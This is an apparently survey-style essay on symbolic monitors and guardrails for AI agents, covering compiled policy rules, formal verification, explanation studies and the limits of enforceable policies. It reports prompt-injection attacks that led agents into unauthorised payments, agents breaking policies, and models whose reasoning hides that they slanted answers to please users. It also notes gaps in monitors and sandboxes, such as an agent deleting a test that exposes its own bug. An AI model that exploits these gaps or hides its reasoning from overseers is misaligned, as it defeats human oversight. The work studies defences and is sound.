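Yu and colleagues catch such rules by replaying them over recordings of an agent that had no monitor. Their program flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool in conversations that ended successfully. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls. The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls, so a person could remove the condition for payments and keep it for reactivation.

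Replaying finds only rules that are wrong nearly all the time. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabins. The agent uses one tool for both operations, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for every basic economy reservation. In a sample of recorded calls from successful conversations, the rule refused 15 attempts to change only the cabin, at least four of which the policy allows. The replay did not flag the rule because its refusals stayed below the 90% threshold.

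Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones did not reveal the mistake either, because one of the 16 airline rules that Yu and colleagues had written as a reference contained the same error. The reference set therefore agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on the airline recordings. The researchers found the error only after another language model compared refusals with the full policy and they checked its objections against the transcripts. An independent second translation is a useful check, but it cannot catch a misreading that both translators share.

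The code that checks a condition can also contain errors. One banking benchmark had no policy, so the researchers wrote one that prohibited any change the account holder had not requested. But their code counted a payment as requested if the recipient already appeared in the account's history. In 8 of 288 simulated attacks, the monitor therefore let an agent follow planted instructions to pay someone in that history. The rule's name and source sentence both looked right, so a reviewer would have had to read the code to find the error.

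### How accurate is the translation?

Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules with their hand-written ones on recordings of an unmonitored agent. The compiled rules refused 97.4% of the airline calls and 80.5% of the retail calls that the hand-written rules refused. With the compiled rules running, the share of the agent's changes that broke a hand-written rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses the compiler had left out.

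Language models often seem to leave things out when they write rules. Yu and colleagues cite a result from AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier. A language model wrote rules for household robots, and about 96% of the cases those rules flagged were real risks, but the rules flagged only 71% of all the risks.

All the NOMOS percentages measure agreement with a hand-written translation, which was incomplete. It began with nine retail rules. An audit found that they covered two clauses poorly and had therefore missed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. The researchers added two rules, and the measured violation rate of the unmonitored retail agent rose from 27.7% to 30.8%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

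The policy can be ambiguous too. The airline requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If the agent announces two changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the agent may have permission for both or only for the first. Under the strict reading, which Yu and colleagues think the wording supports, 66.3% of the unmonitored agent's changes broke a rule, compared with 36.8% under the lenient reading. A compiler can't determine which reading is right, because that depends on what the airline wants.

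### Proving the policy code

NOMOS limits the model to a list of prepared conditions. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model write the policy as a Python program, then tries to prove the program correct. One sample request in the paper is that an agent must not send email to addresses outside the company. The system handles such a request in four steps.

1. A language model writes a function that decides whether to allow an action, along with a contract for the function.
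2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, for example whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible answers itself.
3. The model writes tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the contract and tries again.

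The contract has the standard form of a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

```
{ precondition }   policy function   { postcondition }
```

Verifying a function means proving that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition will be true when it ends. For the email rule, the postcondition might be that the function returns "allow" only if every address in the "to" field belongs to the company. The verifier can prove this for every possible list of addresses.

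But the proof would also succeed if the model had omitted the "bcc" field from both the function and the contract, and the agent could then copy an outsider on every email. The same model writes both from the same request, so they may well share a mistake, as the two sets of airline rules did. Step four also lets the model revise the contract when a proof fails, so it can make the proof succeed by requiring less of the function.

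The proof also does not cover the function's inputs. While the agent runs, a language model reads the agent's text and extracts the details the function needs. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text gives one recipient's name without her address, but the expected output contains a complete address for her. The function would then apply the company rule correctly to an address the model had guessed.

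Miculicich and colleagues tested the whole VeriGuard system on two sets of access-control decisions. It was right on all the hospital cases and on 95% to 97% of the web-browsing cases, depending on the model. Hard-coded rules from earlier work scored 81% and 78%, respectively. On the web cases, VeriGuard missed at most 1% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong.

It is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. In one test, simulated attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on average without a defence and about 10% with the model's first draft of the policy. The rate fell to zero after the clarification and testing steps, before the verifier had proved anything. Proofs could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark, but this test could not show that.

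Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the contract matches their intention. Most users would find this hard. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out that most software developers have never learned the logic needed to write such conditions, and the people who know what a refund policy should allow are often not developers.

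### Reviewing the draft by hand

LeanGuard depends on expert review. Software drafted its 45 rules, which cover 43 tools, and people then corrected them. The resulting code is 583 lines, short enough for one person to read closely. The number of rules is a poor measure of the work involved, since the airline's 14 rules took 288 lines and the shop's 17 took 97.

Experts who read the same policy can also disagree about what it requires. Working with the same benchmark, Sankar and colleagues describe LeanGuard's limit of one modification per retail order as stricter than the shop's policy, while Yu and colleagues write that the shop permits only one. A proof could show that the checker enforces either version, but it could not show which version the shop meant.

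### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most projects. According to Dafny, the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, and experts had to write them. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would make such proofs much cheaper. A model's mistakes do little harm here because a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and makes the model try again if the proof is invalid.

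This has largely happened. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) then reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), with hundreds of thousands for a typical program, far more than any team would write by hand.

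The project could cover so many libraries partly because nobody had to write a new specification for each one. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the tested code finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled processor and operating system.

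These guarantees are valuable, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. But almost every program should avoid crashing, whatever its purpose, and a program can refund the wrong customer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs. They break the implicit rules for how a program should work, and automated tools rarely detect them. An agent that charges a stranger's gift card makes the same kind of error, since the payment system works normally.

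Proofs can show more than that a program won't crash when someone has already written down exactly what the program should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Fermat's Last Theorem is an even clearer case, because it fits on one line and mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what it means. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

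A company's refund policy is much easier to understand than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is harder to state exactly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove and modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this view, but the NOMOS results support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

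Language models can also help with specifications by generating questions about ambiguities, as in VeriGuard, or by reviewing refusals, as in the NOMOS audit. But no program can reject every bad specification the way a proof checker can reject every bad proof, because the policy's author may never have considered a given case. For example, someone at the airline has to decide whether one "yes" covers two changes.

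## What do the generated explanations explain?

A symbolic monitor can print the rules it applied, even if those rules are poor. The printout describes the monitor's own reasoning, not what went wrong inside the network. An error raises three separate questions: why the monitor flagged the output, why the output is wrong, and why the network produced it.

### Too tall for a traffic cone

In Gilpin's test on street data, her program changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and the monitor flagged the object as too tall.

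| Question | Answer | Does the monitor's explanation contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the monitor raise an alarm? | The object was taller than a cone should be | Yes |
| Why is the label wrong? | The object is a pedestrian | Only a clue, the height |
| Where did the label come from? | A script chose it at random | No |

We know the last answer only because Gilpin planted the error. With a real vision network, finding it would take further work. The height did not influence the script's choice, so an engineer who took "too tall" as the cause of the error would be mistaken.

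The height narrows down the possible faults, but the same message would fit more than one. A network might have mistaken a person in an orange coat for a cone. A correctly labeled cone could also trigger the alarm if its height were measured badly, and Gilpin's program did change the sizes of some objects.

Some of the printed reasons are misleading. In the same example, a car's label became "pedestrian". The monitor usefully flagged the object as too wide and too deep, but also flagged it as too far from the street. The object's position had not changed from the uncorrupted data, where the monitor had accepted it. The extra reason follows from the monitor's rules about pedestrians, but an engineer who checked the position data would find nothing wrong.

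The monitor can answer the first question exactly, because the rules in its record produced the verdict. A sentence written from that record may be less exact. When LeanGuard denies a tool call, its formal policy determines the list of failed rules. The accompanying plain-language hint only paraphrases that list, and Sankar and colleagues note that nothing verifies the hint.

Explaining why a network produced a label requires other methods, some of which Gilpin reviews in her thesis. One covers parts of a picture in turn and records which parts affect the output. Another, LIME, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. Gilpin planned to combine her monitor with methods that examine a network's internals, so that one explanation could cover both the network and the monitor's verdict.

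### Easy to follow or accurate

Gilpin wants explanations to be interpretable, so that a person can follow them, and complete, so that they describe the system accurately, but these goals conflict. A list of every calculation in a network is complete, but a person couldn't follow it. An explanation like "it looked like a cone" is easy to follow but predicts almost nothing. Compromises between them face the same problem. For example, Gilpin describes DeepRED, a method that converts a network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree can match the network closely, but it can also become very large.

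For the monitor's own decisions, the conflict between readability and completeness is mild. "Too tall" is easy to read but incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the monitor would also flag a cone one metre high. Adding the measured height and the limit would fix that in a few words. But even a complete record of the monitor's rules would not help anyone predict the network's next mistake.

Gilpin thinks it is unethical to simplify an explanation to increase trust, since doing so may hide the system's faults. She wants systems to offer more detail to anyone who asks, even if it is harder to follow. She also repeats another researcher's warning that developers who rely on people's ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, a criticism that could also be made of her own user study.

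### What a hundred people found convincing

Gilpin and Kagal recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half of the explanations were about vehicle plans and half about descriptions of scenes, and each half covered both inputs the monitor had labeled reasonable and inputs it had labeled unreasonable. In one explanation, the monitor rejected a description of a moving laptop because laptops need something else to move them and the description mentioned nothing that could.

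The average rating was 3.94. Explanations of "reasonable" verdicts scored slightly higher than those of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations about scenes scored slightly higher than those about driving, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gilpin suggests that people tend to favour positive examples and may know less about traffic rules.

Participants rated only how convincing each explanation was, so the study measures persuasion. They could give reasons for their ratings, but they did not have to decide whether a verdict was right or find a fault. An explanation can be convincing for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Most people already believe that laptops don't move by themselves, so participants may have been rating their agreement with the verdict. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who saw the verdicts alone or with irrelevant reasons.

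A bad explanation isn't always persuasive. Few people would accept, for example, that a hamburger is an animal. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a participant reported spotting errors in an AI system's logic by reading its explanations. But participants said they used the explanations more often when the system was right (56%) than when it was wrong (48%), which is when they needed them most.

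### Does the explanation help anyone find the fault?

A better test would give people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and measure whether the explanations help them tell the two apart. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports such a test with 125 people. They judged a language model's answers to difficult maths and science problems, most of which they could not confidently solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

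| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, including a wrong one. People shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod et al. conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but by the difference in the last column, the full reasoning did just as well. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

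People's helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They most often called the one-sided argument helpful (83% of responses), although it led them to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they judged 56% of the answers correctly, compared with 67% when they did not.

Finding and fixing a fault is a harder test. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave each of 103 people a short Python program with a bug and one of three error messages: Python's standard message, a short rewrite with a hint, or a longer rewrite that explained the likely cause. A repair counted only if the program passed hidden tests. People rated the short rewrite as clearer and less demanding, but neither rewrite significantly improved how often or how quickly they fixed the bug.

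The rewrites may still have been useful. With about 35 people in each group, even a difference of 20 percentage points in the share of bugs fixed might not have been statistically significant. A small, old language model wrote the messages, and a better one might have given better hints.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports a much more positive result. Ten people with technical jobs and ten without tried to work out why a coding agent had failed. The technical group identified the cause with 42% accuracy from the raw log, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and 89% with a structured report containing a diagram, a diagnosis and suggested fixes. The other group scored 18%, 52% and 76% under the same three conditions.

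However, the report stated a cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. The program that classified the failures was right in 26 of 32 cases, and the study doesn't show whether people noticed when it was wrong. Each person also saw only one failure in each format.

In the equivalent test for a commonsense monitor, researchers would give two groups of engineers logs from a car with known faults. One group would see the monitor's reasons along with its alarms, and the other would see only the alarms. The researchers would count how often each group found the faulty part. They should include misleading reasons, such as the one about the relabelled car's position, to see whether those make engineers slower.

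### A language model's own account

Language models can also give reasons, which are often easier to read than a monitor's. Many current models generate a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. The answer can depend on things this passage leaves out, even though the passage looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. A monitor, by contrast, computes its verdict from the rules and facts it lists.

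Researchers test explanations for omissions by planting a hint and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
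| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answer did not mention the hint in about two thirds of cases, while the reasoning mentioned it in 88%. But the study counted mentions by keyword, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it is following it.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, then asked questions whose answers those preferences might sway. One question concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers counted how often the models' reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

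All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. This is a problem for anyone who oversees agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information from tools. Instructing the models to state how each source had affected the answer narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models but widened it for four.

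*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In Gilpin's terms, such an account may be incomplete but accurate in what it states.

Even when the reasoning contains the step that mattered, a reader may not recognise it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by having the model continue from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for an error. The first check had no effect, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two checks look much alike, and language models that tried to pick out the important steps scored far below the best score the measurements allowed.

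### Where no rule exists

A monitor's explanation is exact partly because it can cite only the rules and facts that somebody has given the monitor. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether an answer about refugees is slanted to please the user, so a monitor can't judge that. A language model can at least attempt the judgement and give reasons for it.

Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too unreliable to block answers automatically, but it could help a person choose which transcripts to read. Most of the useful information came from the context and the answer. Adding the answering model's reasoning raised the AUROC by at most 0.02, with no clear gain when the preference came from a tool.

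The same division appears in the work on customer-service agents. Sankar and colleagues used an LLM judge partly because it could consider requirements they had not turned into formal rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for using symbolic guardrails wherever possible but accepts that some requirements still depend on a model's judgement. The only explanations available for those requirements are imperfect.

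### Detecting, informing and guiding

People can use a monitor's output to detect a fault, to inform a person about it, or to guide the system's next attempt. The evidence is strongest for detection. In Kang's tests on video and other data, 291 of the 300 alarms the researchers checked pointed to real errors. But those monitors returned only a score, so the result is evidence about the alarms' accuracy but not about explanations.

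In ADE, the reasons themselves contribute to detection, because the synthesizer compares them to decide which part of the car to trust. ADE made more correct judgements with the synthesizer than without it, though only on errors that Gilpin had inserted.

The evidence that the explanations inform people is the weakest. Gilpin's study measured how convincing the explanations were, and the fault-finding studies by Moraru and Joshi tested explanations written by language models.

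Some experiments test whether explanations help an agent with its next attempt by comparing denials that include reasons with denials that don't. Including reasons reduced the number of calls LeanGuard blocked from 983 to 719, although the two-point rise in completed tasks could be chance. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 70 cases. Agents that received only the message "Tool call denied" completed the user's task in 32.5% of the cases with a denial, about the same as agents that received no message (34.9%). Telling the agent which condition had failed improved recovery without letting more attacks through.

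Feedback can also help when a tool fails without an error message. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a detector added a warning to the tool's result, and the agents' success rate rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The comparison group received no warning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being alerted at all. Nearly half the time, the agents responded by switching to a substitute tool listed in the warning.

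The content of the feedback matters, especially for small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six models it tested became more likely to write a failed call again once the call and its error message were in the transcript. They wrote the identical call in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call itself in the transcript. On tool calls, the error message made the effect slightly worse, perhaps because it repeated the tool and argument. LeanGuard's hints may work better because they name the next step, such as asking the customer to confirm.

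## Could such monitors oversee general-purpose agents?

The best evidence for symbolic guardrails comes from agents with fixed jobs, and only some of it applies to general-purpose agents. LeanGuard's customer-service agents had fixed jobs and short lists of tools, so people could turn much of the agents' policies into code. A general-purpose agent takes on whatever its user asks, and its tools, such as a command line or a web browser, can do almost anything.

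### Ninety-three requirements out of 126

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Yining Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the policies of three domain-specific agents: the airline agent from *τ²-Bench*, an in-car voice assistant, and an assistant for electronic medical records. After setting aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on, they asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the remaining 126 requirements. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

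| Agent | Requirements | Code can enforce | Checking the call's details is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Most of the checks are very simple. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the program compares the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. Other simple methods include a fixed confirmation screen and a prepared message that replaces the agent's own summary of what it did. Together, these methods cover 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or a program that tracks where information goes.

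Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without these checks. In both cases the agent had the whole policy in its instructions.

| Test | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
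| Medical records, hostile user, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule, because the program rejects every call that would. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the checks. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent told why its call was blocked tries something better instead of finishing with a wrong result.

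The gains for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but those for the airline were not, since there were only 50 tasks. LeanGuard's agents did worse in the shop when a monitor was running, so such checks can reduce performance. The violation rates may also overstate how often agents acted harmfully. If a check needed a detail such as the customer's ID and the agent could not supply it, the run counted as a violation, although the action might have been harmless.

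The airline rate fell from 52% to 20% between the two models, both now old, and would probably be lower still with a current one. Even a low rate may be too high for a company that cannot risk leaking a single patient database, and a simple check reduces the rate to zero for the rules it covers.

The medical policy is weaker evidence than the other two because language models wrote it. Hong and colleagues also left out ten medical rules they considered enforceable, because they lacked the expertise to write them. One such rule would list the right dosage units for each drug, which a doctor or pharmacist could provide. "Enforceable" here sometimes means that code could enforce the rule once an expert had supplied the facts.

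### Fifty-five benchmarks without general rules

The same experiment is hard to run on general-purpose agents because hardly anyone has written down the rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether tool-using agents behave safely or securely, and sorted them by the information they give the agent.

| What the benchmark tells the agent | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents |
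|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safety or security | 38 | 11 |
| A goal with undefined terms | 14 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for all its tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for one task at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

A typical goal with undefined terms is for the agent to refuse anything "unsafe". Benchmarks that give no rules rely on the agent's common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it that safety comes before obedience.

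That is an easy case, but the benchmarks conflict on harder ones. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to share such information where the social context is suitable. In a third benchmark, for sales software, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, and another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no single rule could satisfy both.

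Rules written for a single task can be checked, but they are hard to extend to an agent that does many different tasks. For example, a rule might require a web-browsing agent to ask permission before it clicks "Create group" on one site, but that rule is useless when the agent goes shopping. Either the user writes new rules for every request, which few people would do, or a language model writes them and may get them wrong.

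Still, these counts cover only what researchers have specified, which may be less than what could be specified. Twenty of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents also lack checkable general rules, although many of those agents have tasks as narrow as the airline agent's. Four of the five that have such rules concern customer service. Some companies may also have good internal rules for their coding agents that never appear in a benchmark.

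The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on recorded runs come fairly close to what is missing, because they apply to types of action, such as moving money or deleting things, whatever the tool is called. But their performance varied by job. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because bank customers routinely move money. In travel, they flagged only 16.5% of the attacks and 11.1% of the harmless runs.

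The lack of approvals in the recordings was part of the trouble, but sorting tools into types was also error-prone. The program sorted them by keyword, and at first it classified some tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals because "Slack" contains "ack". That error is easy to fix for a known list of tools, but a general-purpose agent may encounter new tools every day.

### What resists code

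Code could not enforce the other 33 requirements in the three policies: nine for the airline, one for the car and 23 for medical records. Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds of requirement among these 33.

- Tone and role. A medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgements of its own.
- Not inventing facts. The airline's agent may only give information that came from the customer or from its tools.
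- Following a procedure. The agent should ask for the customer's details first and the trip details second.
- Common sense. The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

A procedure is on the list, even though temporal rules handle order well, because those rules only work with recognisable events. Here the steps are questions in a conversation, and no tool call marks when the agent has asked one.

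The compensation rule is less precise than it looks. If a customer writes, "I missed my sister's wedding because of you. What are you going to do about it?", some airline managers would count that as a request for compensation and others wouldn't. The rules in Gilpin's monitor about what can move or be eaten don't help decide such cases. So some of the requirements that current guardrails don't cover call for a different kind of common sense from the kind her monitor had.

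Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can enforce this, but few annoyed customers would reply with only that word, and the rule doesn't stop the agent from promising a voucher in conversation. For the booking procedure, developers could split the agent into one part that collects the customer's details and another that then plans the trip. That would enforce the order more strictly, but it would require rebuilding the agent.

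### Never, eventually and in other runs

Monitors cannot enforce some policies for a different reason. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program before a forbidden step.

1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails on its own.
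2. The monitor can't see the future. The program might end at any point, so the monitor can't let a run break the policy now in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run at some point, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, a technical term for policies requiring that some specified bad thing never happens.

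```
A run breaks a safety property  ⇔
    after some step i, every possible continuation
    of the run's first i steps also breaks it
```

In other words, there is a step after which nothing can repair the violation. The table gives an example for an agent and two policies that do not have this form.

| Type of policy | Example | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| This never happens | After it opens the payroll file, the agent never sends a message outside the company | Yes |
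| This eventually happens | After it charges a customer, the agent eventually books the flight | No |
| A comparison of several runs | The agent's shortlist of job applicants does not depend on their sex | No |

To enforce the payroll rule, the monitor only needs to record whether the agent has opened the file. After the agent opens it, the monitor blocks every outside message.

The flight rule is like the earlier rule requiring a confirmation message after every refund. In both cases, the agent might still comply on its next step, and stopping it would guarantee a violation. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

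A deadline helps only partly. If the rule is that the agent must book within ten steps, a monitor can satisfy it by halting the agent after nine, which leaves the customer without a ticket. If the limit is ten minutes, halting doesn't work either, because time passes even when the agent is halted. A monitor that can act on its own has more options, such as refunding the customer when the session ends without a booking. LeanGuard only denies a call and lets the agent try another, which does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

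The shortlist rule fails the first condition because one run shows whom the agent chose, but not whom it would have chosen if the same applicants had been of the other sex. A tester can find out by running the agent twice, changing only the applicants' sex between runs. The earlier question of whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics raises the same problem, and researchers studying it also had to look beyond single answers.

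An organisation can often enforce a stricter rule instead. It could remove every mention of sex from the applications before the agent reads them, although names and hobbies might still reveal it. Stricter rules also block harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, Schneider points out, a policy that permits no runs at all satisfies every safety property but makes the system useless. LeanGuard's read-only agents were partway to that extreme.

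Schneider's result does not explain most of the 33 requirements that could not be written as code. "Do not offer compensation unless the customer asks" is a safety property. Once the agent has made an improper offer, the rule is broken for good, and a monitor could stop the agent just before it sent the message. But the theory assumes that a program can tell whether each step is forbidden, and no simple program can tell whether a customer has asked for compensation. A more expressive logic would not help, because the difficulty is in recognising the events that the rule is about.

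### Many ways to send a message

The payroll rule has the same weakness if the agent has broad tools. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one, including ways hidden deep in the system. An airline's agent has few ways to send a message, but an agent with a command line could upload the file with any of several programs, publish it in a code repository, or write a script that sends it the next day.

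LeanGuard requires a description of which records each tool reads or changes, and people reviewed these descriptions for 199 tools. Nobody can write such a description for a command line, because its effect depends on the command. LeanGuard therefore blocks tools like this altogether. According to Sankar and colleagues, calls to such tools made up 13% of the 24,461 calls that LeanGuard stopped in attack tests across six domains. Blocking them is cautious, but it prevents a coding agent from doing much of its job.

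The medical experiment by Hong and colleagues included a small test of broad tools. The agent had either two general tools that could send any web request to the records system or eight single-purpose tools. Neither version had guardrails.

| Medical agent, GPT-5 | Two general tools | Eight specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule, ordinary users | 39% | 23% |
| Runs that broke a rule, hostile users | 78% | 62% |
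| Ordinary tasks completed | 64% | 59% |

Giving the agent narrower tools reduced violations without any new rules, and lowered the number of completed tasks by a few at most. This is probably the easiest protection for a company whose agent does not need to be general-purpose. Even with the narrower tools, the agent still broke a rule in nearly a quarter of ordinary runs.

For agents that need a command line, engineers can put the check in the operating system. A sandbox limits which files a program can change and which computers it can contact. It acts when the program tries to open a file or a connection, so it doesn't need to interpret the command that started the program. A rule like "No changes outside the project folder" applies to every task and can be checked, and the 55 benchmarks lack general rules of this kind.

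The disadvantage is that an operating system works at the level of files and connections, which Schneider calls a coarse basis for deciding what a program needs. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project can't distinguish deleting an obsolete test from deleting the test that exposes the agent's own bug, because both are permitted changes to a permitted file. A rule against deleting any tests would block both.

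Neither a sandbox nor a check on tool calls covers harm done by words. In LeanGuard's tests, attacks that tried to make customer service and travel agents tell the user something harmful succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the monitor, compared with 41.0% without it. Some types of direct attack on medical agents, such as making the agent ignore a patient's allergies, still worked 21% to 37% of the time. Kekatos and colleagues also say that their monitor cannot judge policies about the meaning of free text. This limitation matters more for general-purpose agents, since much of what people ask them for is text, such as advice, reports and code.

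### Proofs about a model of the world

One response is to make the formal part much more ambitious. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

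Gilpin's monitor is like a very small version of this, with ConceptNet as its world model and a table of permitted roles as its specification. But it only checks whether a description is reasonable, while the proposal requires predicting an action's consequences.

For an agent that runs a building's heating, engineers have good equations for how the building warms and cools, and the specification could be that the pipes never freeze. A verifier could then check each plan against the coldest weather the world model allows. If the same agent also writes to the tenants, the world model has to include how a tenant will react to a letter and the specification has to define a harmful letter, and the heating equations provide neither.

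The verifier has advanced the most of the three parts, now that language models can write very long proofs. But making proofs easier to write does not provide a specification for an agent that answers email. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency created a programme around the proposal, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director.

Sceptics think the world model is the real obstacle. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof is about a model, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well enough. Two earlier examples fit this argument, since LeanGuard's proof assumes that the company's records are true, and Volvo's simulation of the Uber crash assumed perfect sensors.

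The objection is weaker when the relevant part of the world is itself software. Whether an airline ticket is refundable depends on a database field that a program can read, and whether an agent has changed a file outside its folder is a fact about the computer. A monitor's model can match reality closely on such questions, and the evidence from domain-specific agents suggests that many useful rules depend on them.

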